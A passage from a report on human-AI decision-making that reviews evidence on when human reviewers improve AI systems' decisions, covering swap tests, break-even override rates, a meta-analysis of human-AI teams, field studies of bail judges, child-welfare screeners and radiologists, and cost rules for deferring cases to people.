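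The researchers counted an admission as correct if the patient needed urgent treatment to stop the bleeding or died within 30 days. They counted sending a patient home as a mistake if the patient died or had to be admitted within 30 days. About 42% of patients had one of these outcomes.

| Who is admitted | Share of patients admitted | Decisions correct | Patients with a bad outcome who were admitted | Other patients sent home |
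|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors decide | 86% | 55% | 99% | 24% |
| Everyone scoring above 1 | 80% | 60% | 98% | 33% |
| Everyone scoring above 7 | 40% | 79% | 73% | 84% |

The share of correct decisions alone is a poor basis for replacing the doctors with a rule. The last rule has the highest share, but it would send home more than a quarter of the patients who came to harm. The rule with a threshold of 1 is a fairer comparison, because it catches nearly as many of the patients in danger as the doctors do and admits fewer of the others.

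The doctors nevertheless knew something the score didn't include. Among 1,000 pairs of patients who were identical on all nine facts, 42 swaps would have increased errors and only two would have reduced them. When the researchers paired every patient they could, they found 66 harmful swaps and four helpful ones among 1,808 pairs, although 265 of these pairs were not exact matches. Fewer than one shuffled set in 1,000 did as well as the doctors. The result also doesn't depend on how much worse it is to miss a dangerous bleed than to admit someone needlessly, because each harmful swap adds one mistake of each kind.

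The doctors may have known, for example, whether a patient was taking blood thinners, which can make bleeding worse and which the score leaves out. In that case, adding this fact to the score would remove much of their advantage. Alur and colleagues point out that the information may be missing from the records of people who have had little contact with the health system, so a doctor who asks these patients could still do better than the score.

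The test shows that the doctors had additional information, but it doesn't measure how much that information helped. Only 70 of the 1,808 pairs were informative, because in the other 96% either the doctors treated the two patients alike or the patients had the same outcome.

### An informed reviewer who makes more errors

Suppose a system gets 20 of 1,000 cases wrong. A reviewer looks at every case, catches half the errors and wrongly overturns 2% of the 980 correct answers. She removes ten errors and adds about 20, so the total rises to about 30.

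This reviewer would do very well on the swap test, given enough cases. Her judgement is highly informative, since she is 25 times as likely to overturn a wrong answer as a right one. But right answers outnumber wrong ones by 49 to one, so only about a third of her overrides are correct. She is in the same position as the observer who notices when Glotz looks tired.

If N is the number of cases, E the number of system errors and c the share of them that the reviewer catches, she breaks even when she wrongly overturns this share of the correct answers:

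w = cE / (N − E)

Here the break-even rate is 10/980, or about 1%. If the system made only five errors and she still caught half of them, the rate would be 2.5/995, or about 0.25%, so she would break even if she spoiled about one correct answer in 400.

The formula treats all errors as equally bad. If the system's errors are missed cancers and the reviewer's are unnecessary second scans, each catch may be worth many false alarms. If one catch counts as much as five false alarms, the break-even share in the first case rises to about 5%, and the same reviewer does more good than harm. The organisation should choose this ratio before it sees the results, because afterwards people who want to keep or remove the reviewer will tend to choose a ratio that suits them.

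The reviewer's doubts may also be useful without giving her the final word. The 30 or so cases she doubts contain half of the system's errors. Sending those cases to somebody with more time, or adding her opinion to the model's inputs, would lose less than letting her overturn every answer she doubts. Only experiments and field records can show whether real reviewers' overrides do more good than harm.

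### Repeating the test when the system changes

A reviewer can go from helpful to harmful without doing anything differently. Suppose a more careful reviewer catches half of the system's errors and wrongly overturns only 0.5% of its correct answers:

| System errors per 1,000 cases | Break-even share of correct answers overturned | Errors after this reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1.02% | 14.9 |
| 10 | 0.51% | 10.0 |
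| 5 | 0.25% | 7.5 |

She reduces the oldest system's errors by a quarter but increases the newest system's errors by half. The benefit of her judgement may actually decline faster than this, because a better model tends to fix the easy errors first, and those are presumably the ones she caught most often.

The organisation should therefore repeat the test whenever the model improves or somebody adds an input, before it relies on last year's result to justify keeping the reviewer. Once a discharge system has a field for who will be at home, a nurse who used to supply that fact may have nothing left to add, even if the model is no better. *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (Ferrario, Facchini and Durán, 2026) notes that researchers can establish complementarity only after the outcomes are known, and that they have a poor understanding of how well it lasts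 as the system is updated and the people learn.

A system that nobody updates also needs retesting, because it may make more errors as the population changes. The reviewer then has more to catch, and one who was not worth keeping two years ago may now be useful. It therefore makes sense to test at fixed intervals as well as after upgrades.

### Errors that people and language models share

A reviewer adds less if she tends to be wrong about the same cases as the system. In *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (ICML 2026), Byun and Wilder studied this problem for forecasts, but they asked when a person can be sure of gaining from an AI whose accuracy on the task is uncertain, rather than what the person adds to the AI.

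In their mathematical model, the person and the AI each receive a noisy signal of the truth. If their errors offset each other, or are at least unrelated, and the AI's signal has some minimum relation to the truth, there is a rule for combining the two that is guaranteed to beat the person alone. If the errors tend to go in the same direction, such a rule exists only when

γ < δv

γ is the largest plausible covariance (a measure of how far two things move together) between the person's errors and the AI's, δ is the smallest plausible covariance between the AI's signal and the truth, and v is the share of the variation in the person's signal that is error. If δ is 0.5 and 20% of the person's variation is error, γ has to stay below 0.1. For a worse forecaster, with 60% error, the limit is 0.3. Better forecasters lose the guarantee at a lower level of shared error. The problem arises only when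 the AI's accuracy is uncertain, because someone who knows exactly how the AI's errors behave can benefit from any new information in its forecast.

Byun and Wilder then compared people's forecasts with those of two OpenAI models from 2025, GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini. On ForecastBench, a set of questions about future events, the correlation between people's errors and the models' errors was 0.963, where 1 is a perfect correlation. For predictions of the results of 43 social-science experiments, it was 0.216. The researchers also tried prompts that told the model to correct likely human errors, to argue against the obvious view or to rely on different information. The correlation became negative in only one of 12 combinations of prompt and task.

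Prompting the model to be contrarian about the social-science experiments made its forecasts less accurate but more useful in combination with people's. Its own mean squared error rose from 0.0285 to 0.0351, but the correlation fell to −0.338. Combining its forecasts with people's then gave an error of 0.00490, compared with 0.00510 under the ordinary prompt. Both were small improvements on 0.00524, the error from the best use of people's forecasts alone.

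The 0.963 probably overstates how alike people and models think. If two forecasters both give a fair coin a 50% chance of heads, their errors are always identical, and so perfectly correlated, although neither has made a mistake. Any forecast of an uncertain event contains some of this shared error due to chance. The human forecasters' error on ForecastBench is also puzzling, because at 0.514 it is about twice what someone would get by answering 50% to every yes-or-no question. The 0.216 seems a safer guide, and it indicates a moderate overlap.

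Other researchers, cited by Ferrario and colleagues, found that people and AI models often make different kinds of errors. The two findings could both be right, since how much the errors overlap may depend on the task and the model. Language models learn largely from what people have written, so they may well pick up some of the same mistaken beliefs.

### Outcomes that nobody sees

All these tests need outcomes, and often the decision determines whether anybody learns them. A bank finds out whether a borrower repays only if it grants the loan, and a parole board finds out whether a prisoner reoffends only if it releases him. This problem of selective outcomes is especially damaging to the swap test, because the informative pairs are those where the officer judged two applicants differently. If her judgement is the decision, she refused one applicant in each of those pairs, and nobody knows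 how that person would have done.

Guessing whether refused applicants would have repaid their loans makes things worse. If the bank assumes they would all have defaulted, every refusal counts as correct and the loan officer's judgement looks better than it may be. If the bank leaves them out, it judges her only on the applicants she approved and never learns about the good customers she turned away.

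Alur and colleagues chose a setting where the problem is smaller, because the hospitals could see whether patients came back after doctors sent them home, although those who died or sought help elsewhere might still be hard to trace. A bank can do something similar by approving a small random sample of the applicants its officers would refuse and limiting the sums at risk. A parole board can't ethically release prisoners at random. It can look at prisoners released by a majority over one member's objection, though these will tend to be the less alarming cases.

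### Outcomes that the decision changes

A consultant worries about a patient, so she orders extra physiotherapy and arranges a visit from a nurse. These measures prevent the trouble she expected and the patient recovers well, but the data count her prediction as a false alarm. If she always prevented the problems she foresaw, the swap test could show no relation between her judgement and the outcome.

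The distortion can also favour the expert. In the emergency departments, admitting a patient counted as correct if the patient then had an urgent procedure to stop the bleeding. But a patient sent home with the same bleed might have recovered without a procedure, and the decision to send them home would then have counted as correct too. At these hospitals a specialist, not the emergency doctor, typically decided on urgent treatment, which reduces this distortion. However, the specialist saw only the patients whom the emergency doctor had admitted, so the 66 harmful swaps may overstate what the doctors knew. Alur and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not deal with decisions that affect the outcome.

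*Discretion in the Loop* (2025) adapts the test for college advisers, whose job is to change how students do. It replaces the expert's prediction with the adviser's action and checks whether the action is related to later outcomes among students with the same administrative data. Advisers who direct their help well should produce such a relation, but so would advisers who picked students at random and helped them, so the relation alone doesn't show good judgement about whom to help. To tell the two apart, the college would have to assign the help at random and check whether the students the advisers had picked gain more from it than the others.

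The cleanest test, where it is ethical, is to record reviewers' opinions without using them in decisions. For a few months, reviewers write down a probability for each case before they see the system's answer, and the organisation makes its decisions as it did before. Reviewers who see the system's answer first will tend to move towards it, and then nobody can tell what they would have thought on their own. Reviewers also need a way to warn the organisation if they believe someone is in immediate danger. The analyst should mark those cases, since the warning will have changed what happened next.

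### Too few pairs, and pairs that don't match

Informative pairs are rare, so even a large archive may contain only a few. When Alur and colleagues used only 100 pairs of patients, six were informative. Five swaps would have increased the errors and one would have reduced them, which gave a p-value of 6.1%. A plain count of five or more out of six gives 10.9%. The published figure is lower because the researchers break ties between real and shuffled data at random, so about half count in the expert's favour. By the usual 5% standard, the doctors would have failed the test with 100 pairs, although they passed easily with 250.

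A negative result from a small test is therefore weak evidence that a reviewer adds nothing. Suppose she can pick the right case in 70% of informative pairs. With ten such pairs, she has only a 15% chance of getting the nine or more right that she needs to pass at the 5% level. With 40, her chance of passing is about 80%. The emergency data yielded 44 informative pairs from 2,000 patients, so a clinic that sees 200 such patients a year could need a decade to collect as many. It would do better to pool its cases with those of other clinics, or to have several reviewers judge the same old files. Old files are suitable only if the reviewers have access to whatever the staff knew at the time, so they can't be used to test a nurse whose advantage comes from talking to patients.

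Looser matching produces more pairs but raises the risk of a false positive. If one patient in a pair has a slightly faster pulse, a doctor who admits only that patient may be responding to the pulse, which is also in the system's data. Alur and colleagues give an upper limit on the resulting risk. If the mismatch in each pair shifts the chance of a swap by 0.1 percentage points, 100 pairs can raise the risk by up to about 10 percentage points.

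When a system reads whole folders of documents, no two cases will be identical, and Alur and colleagues say that their pairing method does not scale well to many inputs. One alternative they mention is to train two models, one on the inputs alone and one on the inputs plus the expert's judgement, and compare them on cases that neither has seen. Pairing cases by the system's score is simpler still, but it can't distinguish a reviewer who has extra facts from one who reads the same facts better.

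The two cases in each pair should also come from similar circumstances. If the night doctor admits nearly everyone, and people who come in at night are sicker than their charts suggest, admission will predict bad outcomes even if the night doctor never looks at a patient. This would show up as expertise in the swap test. Pairing patients whom the same doctor saw on the same shift removes the problem, as does giving the system each patient's arrival time.

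## Experiments and field records of people and systems deciding together

A reviewer who knows something an AI system doesn't can still make its decisions worse. In experiments, a person and an AI system deciding together have on average done worse than the better of the two alone. But the results vary too much for the average to predict how well a particular arrangement will work, so a designer can learn more by comparing the cases that went well with those that didn't.

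### The average of 106 experiments

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) reviews experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023 that reported how well people did alone, the AI did alone and the two did together. The search found 5,126 papers, of which 74 qualified. Those 74 described 106 experiments, which yielded 370 comparisons because many tested several set-ups or measures.

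Some experiments counted correct diagnoses and others measured errors in a forecast. To compare them, the researchers converted every result to Hedges' g, which expresses a difference relative to how much individual scores vary:

g ≈ (average score of the pair − average score of the baseline) / standard deviation

The full formula corrects for overestimation of the difference in small experiments. If test scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, a g of −0.23 means the pair scored 2.3 points below the baseline.

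That was the average result for the pair compared with the better of the person and the AI alone, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.39 to −0.07. Compared with the person alone, the pair's average result was +0.64, or 6.4 points higher on the same test. If people score 60 alone and the AI scores 69 alone, a pair that matches both averages scores between 66 and 67.

The estimated gain over people alone may be too high, because the researchers found signs of publication bias in favour of such gains. They found no such signs for the comparison with the better partner. However, that comparison is slightly unfair to the pairs, because the baseline is whichever partner scored higher in the experiment, and when the two are close, the higher score is partly luck.

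About 98% of the variation in the results came from real differences between the experiments rather than sampling error, so a deployer shouldn't read −0.23 as a prediction for their own system.

### Who was better alone

Vaccaro and colleagues found large differences when they split the comparisons by who was better alone, and smaller ones when they split them by type of task:

| Comparisons in which | Pair against the better partner (g) | 95% confidence interval |
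|---|---|---|
| People were better than the AI | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| The AI was better than people | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |
| The task was to choose among set options | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| The task was to create something | +0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |

One set of experiments illustrates the first two rows well, because it used the same interface, the same pool of participants and an equally accurate AI for different tasks:

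| Correct answers | Fake hotel reviews | Bird photographs |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 55% | 81% |
| AI alone | 73% | 73% |
| Together | 69% | 90% |

If the errors of people and AI were independent, sending each case to whichever of them would get it right would have produced about 88% accuracy on the reviews and 95% on the birds. Both pairs could in theory have gained about 15 points, but the bird pair gained nine and the review pair lost four. The 88% is misleading because people who score 55% at spotting fake reviews do little better than a coin flip. A coin flip would also be right on half of the AI's errors, but nobody could tell which half.

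Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI on it. Malone says this is "probably" so in MIT Sloan's *When humans and AI work best together*. The experiments didn't test it, because the review and bird tasks differ in many ways besides people's skill at them. Another possible explanation is that people made the final decision in more than 95% of the systems. When the AI was better, the decision was therefore usually left to the less accurate of the two, and each departure from the AI's advice was more likely to do harm. Separating the two explanations would take experiments in which the AI sometimes makes the final decision.

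The result for creative tasks is less certain because it rests on only 34 comparisons and its confidence interval includes zero, although the difference from decision tasks is statistically significant. MIT Sloan's press release, *Humans and AI* (2024), nevertheless claims that collaboration on such tasks often beat both people alone and AI alone. The result also has little bearing on most human oversight, which involves choosing among set options, such as whether to approve or reject a benefit claim.

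Some popular remedies, including showing the AI's confidence or an explanation of its answer, made no significant difference. The type of participant made no significant difference either, which weakens the objection that the pairs did badly because researchers recruited the wrong people, though it doesn't rule it out for any particular profession.

### What the 2023 cut-off leaves out

GPT-4 came out in March 2023, so the meta-analysis has very little evidence on people working with today's language models. Its results suggest that as models overtake people at more tasks, more pairs will resemble the one that judged hotel reviews, where giving the person the final decision was a disadvantage. But a reviewer can question a language model, give it a missing fact and ask it to reconsider, none of which was possible with a classifier that returned only a label. This could help pairs solve cases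 that neither partner would have solved alone. It could also give the model more chances to persuade a reviewer to drop a correct objection.

Byun and Wilder used a formula to combine people's forecasts with those of a 2025 language model, so the small gains they got don't settle this.

Newer trials need to report how the AI performs alone. Vaccaro and colleagues complain that the few studies of generative AI that measured performance mostly compared people using AI with people working without it.

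### House prices with and without a photograph

Hemmer and colleagues directly tested whether a person and an AI system working together benefit from information the system lacks. They trained a model to predict the asking prices of American houses from the street, city, floor area and number of bedrooms and bathrooms. They had a photograph of each house but withheld it from the model.

They then asked 101 people online to value 15 houses. For each house, participants gave their own estimate, saw the model's estimate with a range of uncertainty, and then adjusted it to give a final answer. A random half or so of the participants also saw the photograph. The average errors were:

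| | Without the photograph | With the photograph |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | $251,282 | $200,510 |
| Model alone | $163,080 | $163,080 |
| Together | $160,095 | $148,009 |

With the photograph, the pair's error was about 9% lower than the model's. Without it, the pair's error was 2% lower, which could easily be chance. Because participants were randomly assigned to see the photograph or not, the photograph very probably caused the improvement.

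This result is an exception to the pattern in the meta-analysis. Even with the photograph, people alone were much worse than the model, yet they improved on its estimates. One likely reason is that they could adjust the model's estimate rather than replace it with their own.

The participants still failed to use much of their advantage. Perfect routing would have reduced the model's average error by $61,970. The participants achieved $27,860 of this reduction but lost 46% of that gain ($12,789) by making other estimates worse, which left a net reduction of $15,071.

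The experiment made the task easier than it often is at work. The participants knew that the model had never seen the photographs, whereas a caseworker may not know what her software lacks. They also practised on two houses and learned the right price after each. The advantage may not last, because a developer can now give the photograph to a model that reads images.

### Miscalculated scores at a child-welfare hotline

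When someone reports possible child abuse or neglect in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, a call screener decides whether to investigate. Since August 2016, screeners have had a tool that uses administrative records to score each case from 1 to 20. If the score for a child's risk of being removed from home reached 18, the screener needed a supervisor's approval not to investigate.

The county later discovered that some of the tool's inputs had been wrong. Database queries had returned zeros for families that did have a history, so some of the scores screeners saw were too low and others too high. Deliberately giving screeners wrong scores would have been unethical, so the fault offered a rare opportunity to study how they responded to such errors. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated the scores and compared them with what screeners did.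 Their data covered 11,802 calls from before and after the tool was introduced.

Screeners investigated 66% of all cases that the tool marked for mandatory investigation, but only 57% of those it had marked by mistake. They did better when a score was too low. Among cases with displayed scores of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher and about 30% of the rest. Their suspicions were often justified, since more than half of the investigated families with scores that were too low received services, compared with 15% of the other investigated families in that range.

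They were worse at catching false alarms. Outside the highest range of scores, they investigated families with inflated scores about as often as families with correct ones. Even when a case was wrongly marked for mandatory investigation, they investigated it more often than not. Judges in Maryland seem to have had the opposite weakness. According to a study that De-Arteaga and colleagues cite, they tended to discount sentencing recommendations that were mistakenly harsh, but were more likely to follow ones that were too lenient for violent crimes.

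The Allegheny screeners may not have noticed any errors. They could open the original records, which contained the correct history, so a screener who read those records and ignored the score would also seem to have corrected it. In cases that should have been mandatory, the investigation rate was about the same whatever score the screener saw. That would happen if screeners had spotted the errors, but also if the score had made no difference to them.

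De-Arteaga and colleagues argue that screeners did use the tool, because the share of such cases investigated rose from 58% to 71% after it was introduced. But if the displayed score made so little difference in these cases, it can't easily explain the rise. The tool may have led screeners to read the records more carefully, or something else may have changed at the same time, though the researchers found no change in policy or in the types of calls.

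The study also has no result for the tool alone, so it can't show complementarity. A "wrong" score here is one that differs from the recalculated score, which is also only a prediction. Some of the differences arose because information about a family changed after the call. The study better supports the narrower claim that people with access to the original records can protect against faulty software. They may be able to do this even if they predict no better than the software does when it works.

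De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest why the screeners did well, but they couldn't test their suggestions. The screeners had the original records and time to read them, and they had learned the job before the tool was introduced. The tool's scores also came without explanations, which may have encouraged the screeners to keep reading the records. If learning the job without the tool helped, screeners hired after 2016 may be worse at catching its mistakes.

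### Bail judges who override an algorithm

Bail judges decide whether defendants wait for trial at home or in jail. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studied 37,855 cases before 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic city between October 2016 and March 2020. An algorithm scored each defendant's risk of missing a court date or being arrested again, and recommended release or detention. The judges could override the recommendation for any reason.

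Of every 100 defendants, the algorithm recommended releasing 84 and detaining 16. The judges overrode 12% of the recommendations to release and 54% of the recommendations to detain, so they detained about ten of the 84 and released about nine of the 16. They released almost as many people as the algorithm recommended, but about a tenth of those they released were people it had recommended detaining.

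To find out whether this exchange helped, the researchers compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate, so that a judge wouldn't look worse merely because she was more lenient. For example, they compared a judge who released 80% of defendants with a rule that released the 80% with the lowest risk scores.

As with parole, nobody knows how the people the judges detained would have behaved. But the court assigned cases to judges more or less at random, so if one judge releases nearly everyone in a risk group, her defendants show roughly how the whole group would behave. The researchers fitted a line through all the judges' results to estimate what would happen if everyone were released. Without this step, their data would have been compatible with anywhere from 0% to 98% of judges doing worse than the algorithm.

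They estimate that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm. On average, the share of released defendants who missed court or were arrested again was 2.4 percentage points higher than it would have been under the algorithm, an increase of about 15%. They also estimate that 69% of the judges did worse than they would have by releasing the same number of people at random.

The claim about random release deserves more caution than the comparison with the algorithm. The estimated share has a standard error of 14 percentage points, so the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 40% to nearly all. The claim also depends on an estimate that 14.7% of defendants would have missed court or been arrested again if the judges had released everyone, compared with 15.9% of those they did release. This implies a rate of only about 9% among the defendants they detained. Another of the researchers'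 methods puts the rate for all defendants at 13.5%, which would imply a rate of only about 2% among those detained, and that is hard to believe.

A lower rate also doesn't mean fewer incidents. If everyone had been released, about 14.7 of every 100 defendants would have missed court or been arrested again. The judges released 83 of every 100, and 15.9% of those released, or about 13, missed court or were arrested again.

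The other 10% of judges, or about six people, did better than the algorithm. The researchers say their estimates for individual judges are generally too imprecise to identify these six, which makes it hard for a court to let only them override the algorithm and have the others follow it. The better judges resembled the others in demographics, politics and years of experience, and overrode the algorithm about as often and in similar cases, but they were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement.

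The difference seems to lie in how the judges used information that the algorithm lacked. Angelova and colleagues built a second algorithm to predict the judges' decisions from the recorded facts alone. The better judges outperformed this imitation, so they had probably added something useful, while the weaker judges did worse than it, so whatever they added was mostly noise. The weaker judges were also more likely to detain low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which another defendant had been arrested for a serious violent offence while awaiting trial. In a survey about setting bail, the better judges gave more weight to mental health, substance abuse and money, and the weaker ones to demographic factors such as race. The researchers call this evidence suggestive because they didn't assign any judge to use particular information.

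The study is a weak test of what a judge can learn by talking to a defendant, because the judges usually decided from a written report before the hearing. Most hearings lasted less than five minutes, with the defendant on a video link, and the judge typically asked no questions. The judges' extra information was mainly material in the report that the algorithm did not use, such as the details of the charge or a note that the defendant was homeless.

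Judges also respond to pressures unrelated to the defendant. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges up for re-election were much more likely to follow a recommendation to detain just before the vote, and went back to normal soon afterwards. Misconduct hardly changed. Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, compared bail cases with and without a recommendation and found that lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions in borderline cases by 30 to 40%, possibly because judges have less to fear from a release that goes wrong if a recommendation supported it. An override rate can therefore reflect how vulnerable to blame reviewers feel as well as what they know.

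Research on other jobs is mixed. Angelova and colleagues cite a 2018 study by Hoffman, Kahn and Li in which the managers who most often overrode hiring recommendations made worse hires. They also cite a finding that doctors and their close relatives follow medication guidelines less often than other people, perhaps because they know more.

### Radiologists with an AI, a patient history or both

Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, separated the effect of AI advice from that of extra information about the patient. They had 227 radiologists read past patients' chest X-rays with no other information, with an AI's predictions, with the patient's history, or with both. The AI, CheXpert, was trained on about 224,000 X-rays and estimated the probability of each condition from the image alone. The history included the treating doctor's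 notes, vital signs and laboratory results.

Most chest conditions have no definitive test, so the researchers measured accuracy against the combined opinion of five experienced chest specialists. They scored the AI by the chance that it gives a higher probability of a condition to a patient who has it than to one who doesn't. Guessing would score 0.5. The AI scored 0.85, better than 78% of the radiologists. A statistical formula that combined a radiologist's reading with the AI's prediction scored 0.88, a modest gain.

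When the radiologists saw the AI's predictions, their estimates moved 18% closer to the AI's but on average became no more accurate. Access to the patient's history moved their estimates 4% closer to the specialists' opinion. Neither kind of information significantly changed the effect of the other.

The AI's predictions had no effect on average because gains and losses roughly cancelled out. They made radiologists more accurate when the AI was confident that a condition was absent, and less accurate when it was uncertain. They also helped radiologists who were unsure, but reduced the accuracy of those already confident that a condition was absent. Extra information should not, on average, worsen the decisions of someone who weighs evidence correctly, so the radiologists must have been using the predictions badly.

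The researchers compared several models of how the radiologists might have combined the evidence. In the model that fitted best, the radiologists gave the AI's prediction too little weight compared with their own judgement, and treated the two as independent evidence even though both came partly from the same X-ray.

Suppose half of a group of patients have a condition, and a shadow on the X-ray raises the probability to 75%, or odds of 3 to 1. The AI's estimate is also 75%, based on the same shadow. The radiologist has learned nothing new and should stay at 75%. If she treats the AI's estimate as independent evidence, she multiplies the odds and gets 9 to 1, or 90%. Giving the AI too little weight would by itself only have made its advice less useful, whereas counting the shadow twice can turn a correct decision into a wrong one.

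The experiment randomised the information readers received, so the effects of the AI and the history are well established for these readers. The two mistakes are an interpretation, though one that fits the data. Lack of effort is not an obvious alternative explanation, because bonuses for accuracy made no significant difference and the participants were about as accurate as the doctors who originally read the X-rays. About 60% of the participants had used AI tools before.

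The estimated value of the history may be somewhat too high, because the specialists had read it too, and a radiologist who sees the same notes will tend to agree with the specialists. The AI is also an older model that reads only images. A newer model could also read the history. That would remove an advantage the radiologists had over CheXpert, but they would still be just as likely to count evidence twice.

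Agarwal and colleagues calculate that, unless radiologists learn to combine the evidence better, most cases should go to a radiologist alone or the AI alone, and few to a radiologist with AI help.

### What separates help from harm

When a person and an AI system succeed together, the best-supported explanation is that the person has a relevant fact the system lacks. Two experiments randomised whether people received such a fact, and people did better with it both times. But having such a fact isn't always enough. The radiologists with a patient history gained nothing on average from the AI, and most bail judges did worse than the algorithm despite having extra information.

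It may matter whether people can tell their own information apart from the system's. A participant who saw a photograph of a house knew that the model hadn't seen it, so she could safely adjust the price for a new roof. A radiologist who suspects pneumonia can't easily tell how much of the AI's prediction comes from the shadow she has already noticed. The two experiments also differ in other ways. The people valuing houses were amateurs and much less accurate than the model, so they had more to gain from its advice. No experiment has varied these factors separately.

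The quality of the system also matters. The child-welfare tool had a fault that gave screeners more errors to catch, and they could catch them by opening a record. To improve on a working algorithm, a bail judge had to predict a person's behaviour more accurately than it did, with no record to show which prediction was right. These differences may explain much of the gap between the two results, but no experiment tested this.

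Override rates don't separate the good cases from the bad ones. The screeners overrode 34% of mandatory investigations, while the bail judges overrode 18% of recommendations overall. It matters more whether people override the right cases. The screeners overrode 43% of the mandatory investigations that the tool had triggered by mistake, so they were somewhat selective but far from reliable. Some of their other overrides may also have been sensible, for example if someone had recently investigated the same family.

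| Possible reason for a good result | Strongest evidence | How far researchers tested it |
|---|---|---|
| The person has a relevant extra fact | House prices, X-rays | Randomised in both experiments |
| The person is better than the system alone | Meta-analysis | Compared across different experiments and tasks |
| The person's overrides are selective | Bail, child welfare | Measured afterwards from decisions and outcomes |
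| The person can check the original records | Child welfare | Not tested |
| The person knows what the system has already counted | House prices against X-rays | Not tested |

An organisation can test the explanations that matter to it. MIT Sloan quotes Vaccaro as recommending randomised trials that compare people, AI and the two together, because many organisations overestimate how well their current arrangement works. A hospital could add a fourth group by randomly splitting the cases that a reviewer handles with the system's help. She would phone the ward before deciding half of them, and see only the file for the other half. If her decisions are better than the system's only when she phones, the hospital should keep the phone call and can stop paying her to reread the file.

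## Dividing the cases between person and system

If people combine an AI system's advice with their own judgement badly, as the radiologists did, an organisation may do better to give each case to either a person or the system. It then has to choose before anyone knows which would get the case right. It can choose well with a simple cost rule when the system's error estimates are good. The rule works least well on unfamiliar cases, where people are supposed to help most.

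### Five arrangements

Deferral is a rule by which the system passes a case to a person instead of deciding it. It is one of several ways to divide the work:

| Arrangement | What the person does | When it suits | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review of every case | Approves or changes each answer | Few cases, serious errors, and a reviewer who has facts the system lacks | Takes the most time, and every override can spoil a right answer |
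| Deferral of selected cases | Decides the cases the system passes on | Many cases, mostly routine, with good estimates of the system's errors | The system may keep a case it should pass on |
| Independent second opinion | Judges the case without seeing the system's answer | Serious errors, and a person and system that make different ones | Somebody has to settle the disagreements |
| Aims and limits set beforehand | Sets the goal, the budget and the forbidden actions | Many quick, reversible decisions with a clear goal | Covers only what people foresaw |
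| An agent that asks for help | Answers questions during a task | Long tasks that depend on local facts or preferences | The agent may not ask, or many agents may ask at once |

Marx and colleagues suggest dividing the work between person and system according to how routine the situation is, how bad a mistake would be, how clear the goal is and how many answers are possible. They would let a system inspect car paint by itself, because it only has to accept or reject a familiar part and a mistake does little harm. For the choice of a site for a new factory, they would have the system screen locations and challenge the managers' reasoning. These criteria are sensible for a first sorting, but they leave out whether the person or the system is more accurate, which the organisation has to measure.

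Most research has studied people and AI systems working on the same case. *Neurosymbolic Human-AI Collaboration* (Scaraggi, Passarella and Conti, 2026) cites a review of more than 100 studies in which the AI most often helped just before or just after the person made their own judgement. There is probably less evidence on dividing the cases between them.

An independent second opinion avoids the radiologists' mistake of counting the same evidence twice. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes a study, ScreenTrustCAD, in which radiologists did not see the AI's results, and a scan that the AI scored above a set level went to a consensus meeting even if no radiologist had selected it. If a radiologist and an AI each miss 20% of cancers, and their misses are unrelated, both will miss only 4%. But if each also wrongly flags 3% of healthy women, the meeting has to discuss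 nearly 6% of them. If the two tend to miss the same cancers, the meeting discusses just as many false alarms but finds fewer extra cancers.

### The deferral rule

Let L be the cost of an error, s the system's chance of making one on this case, h the person's chance, and c the cost of the person's time. It pays to send the case to the person when

s · L > h · L + c

or, dividing by L, when

s > h + c / L

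Suppose an error costs $1,000, the person errs 8% of the time, and each case takes $20 of their time. A case the person decides then costs $100, made up of $80 in expected errors and $20 in time. The system's errors cost the same when its error rate is 10%, so the organisation should send the person every case where the system's error rate is higher than that. At 9%, the system is slightly less accurate than the person but should still decide, because the person would save only $10 in errors and take $20 of time.

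The threshold depends on the cost of an error. It rises to 28% if an error costs $100 and falls to 8.2% if an error costs $10,000. At the lower threshold, the person should decide nearly every case on which they are more accurate.

With the original costs, suppose 1,000 cases fall into three groups, and the person errs on 8% of each:

| Cases | System's error rate | Cost if the system decides | Cost if the person decides |
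|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | 2% | $16,000 | $80,000 |
| 150 | 6% | $9,000 | $15,000 |
| 50 | 40% | $20,000 | $5,000 |
| All 1,000 | 4.5% | $45,000 | $100,000 |

Sending only the last 50 cases to the person brings the total cost to $30,000, a third less than using the system alone. This happens even though the person sees only one case in 20 and is less accurate than the system on average.

The rule requires the person's error rate on the cases they will receive, which are usually harder than average. If the person errs on 8% of all cases but 25% of hard ones, the threshold for the hard ones is 27%. The organisation can measure this error rate by giving staff a sample of cases that the system would defer and whose correct answers are already known.

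When some errors cause greater losses than others, the organisation should replace s · L with the chance of each kind of error multiplied by the loss it causes. A system that is 5% likely to be wrong when it clears a patient may need a person, while one that is 15% likely to be wrong when it orders a cheap extra scan may not.

### Learning the choice from data on both parties

The simplest deferral systems give a person every case in which the system's confidence is below a fixed level, regardless of what that person is good at. Suppose the system errs on 12% of claims for each of two kinds of benefit, while a caseworker errs on 4% of one kind and 25% of the other. With the same costs as before, the caseworker would save $60 on each claim of the kind she knows well and lose $150 on each of the others. A rule that deferred every claim with an expected error rate above 10% would send her both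 kinds.

Researchers call the alternative "learning to defer". As Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues (2026) explain in *Strategic Decision Support for AI Agents*, it routes uncertain cases to an expert whose decision replaces the model's. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel proposed the approach in *Predict Responsibly* (2018). The training data contain past cases with the file, the right answer and the answer the person gave. For each case, the training program works out the loss from whoever would have decided it:

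loss = (1 − d) · (model's loss) + d · (person's loss + c)

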